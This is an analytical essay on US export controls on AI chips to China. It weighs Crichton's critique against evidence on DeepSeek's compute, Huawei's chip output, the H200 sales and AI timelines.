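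Crichton's own account of Intel's problems weakens his objection to a government stake in the company. In a 2024 interview with OSV, an investment firm, he said that Intel had the talent to recover but that its shareholders would never give its leaders the five years they needed. A government stake is one way to give Intel a more patient shareholder, and Crichton did not say who else should rescue the company. He distinguished the stake from the CHIPS Act, which he said was not about owning companies, but a subsidy does not make shareholders more patient.

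Intel was still operating in mid-2026, when its chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, discussed its future in T. Rowe Price's *The Long View*. Whether large chip designers hire Intel to make their chips is a better test of the rescue than the company's survival.

### China's carmakers and "Powering Up"

Crichton thinks state capitalism sometimes works. In the August 2025 episode he said that China had used creative destruction very effectively within a state-directed economy, and had taken over the solar panel and electric vehicle industries that way. Patel similarly said that Chinese carmakers receive subsidies but also face the fiercest competition in the world. Crichton was unsure whether chips would be next, because the technology is so complex and only a few fabs have the most advanced machines.

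One of Crichton's Riskgaming simulations, "Powering Up", deals with China's dominance in electric vehicles. He told OSV that his games have no judges and that players follow incentives, such as a share price or a poll rating, rather than instructions. This suggests that he attributes industrial success more to what companies and officials stand to gain than to a planner's orders. But a designer chooses the incentives, so a game's result is not independent evidence about China.

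He was also building a game about the fabs in Phoenix, Arizona. The fabs need water in a desert where some farms have held water rights for 150 years and developers must prove they have a 100-year supply before building houses.

### Taxes and rules at home

Crichton favours many small fixes over a grand plan. In Lux Capital's *How to turn around America’s tech-industrial decline, now* (2025), he praised the detailed, small-scale approach of a collection of 27 policy proposals, to which he had contributed two sentences. One proposal would let federal manufacturing institutes, each set up around a single technology, combine several technologies to solve a factory's problem.

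His first *City Journal* feature, from early 2024, criticised three policies he thought were slowing the technology industry's recovery. In his summary for Lux Capital, he said tougher antitrust enforcement was making it harder to sell startups, which he had called vital in 2022. He also objected to new federal rules for private investment funds, which an appeals court struck down in June 2024.

His third target was Section 174 of the tax code. Until 2022 a company could deduct its research spending from its income in the same year. From then on it had to spread the deduction for research done in America over five years, starting halfway through the first, so it could deduct only 10% in year one.

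A startup that earns $1 million and spends all of it on American software engineers has made no profit, and under the old rule it owed no tax. Under the new rule it could deduct only $100,000 in the first year, so it owed 21% corporate tax on the other $900,000, or $189,000. If its income and spending stayed the same, its deductions would rise each year and reach the full $1 million in year six. By then it would have paid $525,000 in tax without making a profit. It could recover the tax later through leftover deductions, but only if it survived and had enough income to use them. Crichton was right that the rule could put a working startup out of business.

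In July 2025 Congress restored the immediate deduction for research done in America, starting with the 2025 tax year, and let smaller companies claim refunds back to 2022. Companies must still spread the cost of research done abroad over 15 years. The change gave startups much of the relief Crichton had wanted and did not require loosening export controls.

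## The case for the controls and the evidence since

AI developers need chips to run the experiments that lead to better models, to train those models, and to answer users. Answering users takes chips for as long as a model is in use, because every answer requires computation and each chip can serve only so many users at once. A country short of compute can therefore train fewer models and serve fewer people, however good its engineers are.

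McGuire wrote *China's AI Chip Deficit* for the Council on Foreign Relations after Trump approved H200 sales in December 2025. He argued that China already equals or surpasses the United States in data, research talent, algorithms, applications and electricity, which leaves compute as the only basis for America's lead. The compute needed for a leading training run has grown about 4.2-fold a year since 2018, so a country whose supply grows more slowly falls further behind every year.

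McGuire also thinks the controls protect American business abroad. American cloud companies were spending seven times as much on AI data centres as their Chinese competitors, and he found no evidence that any Chinese company owned and ran a large cluster of AI chips outside China. Chinese open-weight models can spread without such data centres, since anyone can run them on American chips, but Nvidia then gets the chip revenue.

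Supporters can favor the controls without believing they will stop China for good. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, conceded in *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* that the controls can at best slow and disrupt Chinese efforts, but still considered them critical to American strategy. This is a good answer to Crichton's "decades too late" argument, since a delay of a few years may be enough while AI is advancing quickly.

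### Whether efficiency can replace chips

Crichton expected scarcity to make Chinese labs more efficient, and DeepSeek is the best-known test. It reported that training V3 took 2,788,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia's H800 AI chips, where a GPU-hour is one chip working for one hour. At an assumed rental price of $2 per GPU-hour, the training would cost $5,576,000. DeepSeek used 2,048 chips, so the work took about 57 days.

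This figure covers only the final training run and leaves out earlier experiments, failed attempts, salaries and data. It also prices the chips as if DeepSeek had rented them for two months. CSIS quoted the researcher Nathan Lambert, who called the final run a "very unhelpful way to estimate actual cost" but a useful measure of how efficiently a lab trains models.

Estimates of DeepSeek's total hardware are far larger. SemiAnalysis, citing anonymous industry sources, put it at about 50,000 chips of Nvidia's Hopper generation, including at least 10,000 H100s, which Nvidia could never legally sell to China. It estimated that DeepSeek and its parent company, the hedge fund High-Flyer, had spent $1.63 billion on servers, almost 300 times the published cost of V3. That ratio exaggerates the difference, because the servers last for years and are also used for other work. But 50,000 chips running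 continuously provide 438 million GPU-hours a year, and V3's final training run would use about 0.6% of them. If the estimate is roughly right, DeepSeek had enough computing power for many experiments.

DeepSeek also started out well resourced. High-Flyer had bought more than 10,000 A100s by mid-2022, before the first controls, when only four other Chinese companies had as many. As a high-speed trading firm, it had experience getting the most out of its hardware.

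There is still good evidence that the controls influenced DeepSeek's engineering. The H800 exchanges data with other chips more slowly than the H100, and CSIS cited the analyst Ben Thompson's observation that many of DeepSeek's improvements suit chips with slow connections. Crichton predicted this kind of creativity under constraint. Some of the improvements were new, but American companies had already found others without publishing them. American labs soon began adapting DeepSeek's methods for their own models, so the benefit was not limited to China.

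DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, did not think ingenuity had made up for the lack of chips. In a July 2024 interview with the Chinese outlet Waves, he said the company's difficulty was the embargo on high-end chips and had never been money. According to McGuire, DeepSeek again named compute as its main constraint in a technical paper in December 2025. The company would gain from looser controls, which is a reason to discount its complaints a little, but they fit its behaviour, since it has kept buying Nvidia chips when it can get them.

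Crichton's 2023 forecast was very accurate about timing but less so about cost. He expected efficiency to be the most important trend over the following 18 months, a period that ended in about December 2024, the month DeepSeek released V3. He also guessed that equally capable models might cost no more than hundreds of thousands of dollars, but V3's final training run alone cost more than five times the top of that range.

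The guess looks more plausible if the target is a 2023 model and the buyer can wait. *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks*, from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, estimates that the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of about six each year. GPT-4 cost at least $100 million to train. At that rate, a $100 million model would cost about $17 million to match a year later, $2.8 million after two years and less than $500,000 after three.

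The true rate may be faster for labs that are catching up. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of 16 to 60 each year. A commenter on the LessWrong version of the essay objected that this result depends on a few models, such as Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, whose developers had used a lot of compute to make up for inefficient methods. Even at the sixfold rate, Crichton was right that a leading model soon becomes cheap to match. Catching up with the leaders is harder, because they use the better methods too.

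The most recent evidence from inside a leading lab supports both sides. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, chief science officer of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, wrote that algorithmic progress has driven most of the growth in capabilities in recent years. Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10^26 operations, and outsiders have usually overestimated its training compute.

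At 40% of its rated 16-bit speed, an H200 would need about 70 million hours to do 10^26 operations. A cluster of 10,000 could finish in a little under ten months, and one of 30,000 in just over three. AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), a Reuters report, says that several large Chinese internet companies each obtained about 10,000 H200s in 2026. The controls therefore do not put a training run of that size out of China's reach, which is a problem for anyone who defends them as a limit on the size of single runs.

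But Kaplan also called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. The two statements are compatible because researchers need chips to run the experiments that lead to better algorithms. The defenders' argument is stronger when it is about a country's total compute, which determines how many ideas its labs can test and how many users they can serve.

By late 2026 the best Chinese open-weight models were some months behind the frontier, though estimates depend on the test:

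- Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how long ago the frontier had reached each open model's score. On 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind.
- Epoch AI found that the most capable open-weight models had been four months behind on average since January 2026.
- Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found a longer delay in hacking and computer security, where the leading open model was GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai.
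- *How far behind are open models?* put the gap at four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones. It was smallest in January 2025, around the release of DeepSeek's R1.

The difference between public and private tests suggests that some open models do better on questions their developers could see and prepare for. The lower estimates therefore probably understate China's lag. All the estimates also leave out models that labs use internally but have not released.

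Even so, a model a few months behind can win customers. SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up?* found in August 2026 that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 could do many of the coding and agent tasks that bring in Anthropic's revenue. Crichton feared something close to this in 2023, although he expected efficient models to win on phones and laptops. Chips don't fully explain the gap. Amazon can buy all the American chips it can afford, yet its open-weight model Ergo was 177 days behind in Raschka's comparison, almost twice as far as Kimi.

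Chinese labs have not overtaken the Americans in the three and a half years since Crichton's essay, as they should have if scarcity had given them a lasting lead in efficiency large enough to outweigh their lack of chips. But they trail by a few months, which is much less than the difference in chip supply might suggest. Smuggled and rented chips may partly explain why the gap is so small, as may distillation, in which a developer trains a model on a stronger model's answers. Distillation helps a lab follow the leader cheaply but is a poor way to overtake it.

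### Whether American sales would hold back Huawei

Crichton's other main argument was that Chinese chipmakers would grow in a market without Nvidia. Huawei, the leading Chinese designer of AI chips, has not grown nearly fast enough to replace Nvidia. McGuire compared the two companies' published plans and found that the best American chips were about five times as powerful as Huawei's best in late 2025. He expected them to be seventeen times as powerful by the second half of 2027. Huawei's planned 2026 chips had a lower processing score than the Ascend 910C it was already selling.

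Huawei hopes to make up for weaker chips by making more of them. McGuire therefore multiplied each company's expected output by the power of its chips, using one estimate for Huawei at the high end of public projections and another twice as large.

| Year | Huawei, main estimate | Huawei, doubled estimate | Nvidia | Huawei's total computing power as a share of Nvidia's, doubled estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
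| 2025 | 400,000 chips | 800,000 chips | 4.5 million chips | about 5% |
| 2026 | 1 million | 2 million | 6.75 million | about 4% |
| 2027 | 2 million | 4 million | 10.1 million | about 2% |

The figures for 2026 and 2027 are forecasts from December 2025, and Huawei's output was uncertain even then. The Commerce Department had estimated 200,000 chips for 2025, while people familiar with Huawei's plans said 300,000 to 400,000. But the gap between Huawei and Nvidia is so large that moderate errors would not change the conclusion. By McGuire's calculation, even if Huawei made a hundred times as many chips in 2027 as in 2025, those chips would have less than half the total computing power of Nvidia's.

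The reason is manufacturing. SMIC, which makes Huawei's chips, is stuck at the 7-nanometre generation because the equipment controls keep it from getting better machines. Memory is another bottleneck. SemiAnalysis thought Huawei could have up to 1.5 million pieces of processor silicon in 2025 but finish only 200,000 to 300,000 chips, because it lacked the high-bandwidth memory that Washington had restricted in December 2024. Some of the silicon came from Taiwan's TSMC, which had made nearly three million pieces for Huawei in 2023 and 2024, in breach of the controls.

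Huawei already has more customers for its chips than it can supply. Shutting out Nvidia adds to Huawei's orders and probably to its prices, but the extra revenue cannot quickly buy machines that no one is allowed to sell to SMIC. Over time, it could help pay for Chinese machines. CSIS reported that Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, told Xi in February 2025 that he was leading more than 2,000 companies towards 70% self-sufficiency across the chip supply chain by 2028. Ren had reason to sound confident in front of Xi, but a programme of that size is what Crichton warned about.

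The H200 offer came closest to testing what American sales would do. Beijing had earlier turned away the weaker H20, which McGuire judged "almost certainly a negotiating tactic" to get better chips. Washington then offered the more powerful H200, but Beijing still held most of them back. According to AsiaOne, about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong in early November 2026 because China had not approved large-scale imports. Chinese officials had reportedly told companies in July that they could buy limited numbers for training models, possibly fewer than 200,000 in total, but should favour Chinese processors for running the models.

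This looks like a deliberate division of the market. Beijing lets in some American chips for training, where Chinese chips are weakest, and reserves the rest of the market for companies such as Huawei. Chinese AI companies want many more American chips than that. By the end of October, an unofficial seller was asking more than 6 million yuan for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier.

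Actual shipments were small. In late August, Stan (2026) reported in *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China* that Nvidia had delivered the first H200s but still forecast no data centre revenue from China. Sales there then rose to $2.4 billion in the quarter that ended on 25 October, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). That was about 2% of the $107.6 billion in data centre revenue that Nvidia reported for the quarter.

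At roughly $25,000 to $35,000 each, these $2.4 billion in sales would cover 70,000 to 100,000 H200s, far fewer than the reported stockpile of 600,000. Either Nvidia had not yet counted most of the stockpile as sold, or Reuters' anonymous sources overestimated it.

On 17 November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company was no longer shipping H200 chips to China and had no current plans to resume. Kress, who replaced Jensen Huang after he resigned the week before, gave no reason for the halt. Huang had argued for years against giving up the Chinese market. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) quotes him as calling such a move a "disservice to our country" as recently as April.

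Beijing's response to the H200 offer counts against the idea that American chips could have flooded the market, because a government that turns away chips its own companies are desperate for could also have turned away cheap ones. But the offer came three years after the first controls, so the response doesn't show what would have happened if America had sold its chips cheaply from 2022. In *Chips*, the investment research firm Gavekal Technologies expects Beijing to tolerate some harm from the November 2026 rule on rented chips if the rule speeds up the adoption of Chinese ones.

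China's market is still open to some American chips. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, which are weak enough to export. The orders are worth more than $35 billion at list price. If Beijing lets the cards in, Nvidia will take far more business from Chinese chipmakers with them than it did with the H200.

Crichton's proposal to dump chips would also leave fewer for American buyers as long as Nvidia cannot make enough for everyone. McGuire wrote that Nvidia could barely keep up with American demand, and calculated that 3 million H200s for China would amount to about 9% of all the computing power Nvidia produced in 2026. They would also have given China more compute than it could make for itself in a year until at least 2028. The objection weakens once supply catches up with demand, but supply was already short when Crichton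 made his proposal in 2023. The chips in Hong Kong are an unusual case because neither country is using them for now.

### How soon the decisive advances come

Much of the disagreement is about timing. The controls reduce China's compute now, but if Crichton is right, they also lead China to make enough good chips of its own sooner. In a hypothetical example, China would have half as much compute as the United States under free trade. Under the controls, it would have a fifth as much until 2032 and 70% as much after that, as Chinese fabs produce more chips. The controls would then leave China with less compute than free trade would if AI's decisive advance came in 2029, but more if it came in 2036.

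The controls are therefore worthwhile if the advance comes before Chinese chipmakers catch up. McGuire's figures suggest that catching up will take a long time, while Ren's target implies a much shorter time. Since only the chip ban gives Chinese chipmakers extra customers, a government that expects a long contest has more reason to keep the equipment controls than the chip ban.

Some people who build AI expect the decisive advances very soon. In March 2025, Anthropic told the White House that it expected systems that match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines by late 2026 or early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* quotes this forecast but is sceptical of the date. But in November 2026 the testing organisation METR found that models were quickly getting better at the skills needed for AI research, and that this progress was becoming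 harder to measure (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*).

Compute would matter even more if AI systems did most of the research on their successors, because chips would then do the work of researchers. A country with ten times the compute could run about ten times as many AI researchers. It would progress less than ten times as fast, since researchers duplicate each other's work and some experiments take time, but a lead of a few months could grow. On this view, it makes little sense to help China now in order to weaken Huawei in the 2030s.

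*Chip production policy won't matter as much as you'd think*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, considers a slower future in which AI adds 1 to 5% to annual economic growth by 2030. AI would then spread everywhere long before the difference in growth gave either country a decisive advantage, and using it well would matter more than owning the chips. A three-month lead in model quality would matter very little in that world, and Crichton's concerns about startups, consumer products and lost customers would matter much more.

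In his 2023 essay, Crichton did not say when he expected AI's decisive advances, but he said the controls had an "extremely exorbitant long-term cost". That harm can outweigh the benefit only if it comes before the US–China contest is decided.

A short lead can also be useful even if there is no single decisive moment. If American models are six months ahead at finding flaws in software, American companies have six months to repair their systems before anyone can download a model that finds the same flaws. That benefit does not depend on who is right about the 2030s, but the controls provide it only to the extent that they caused the lead.
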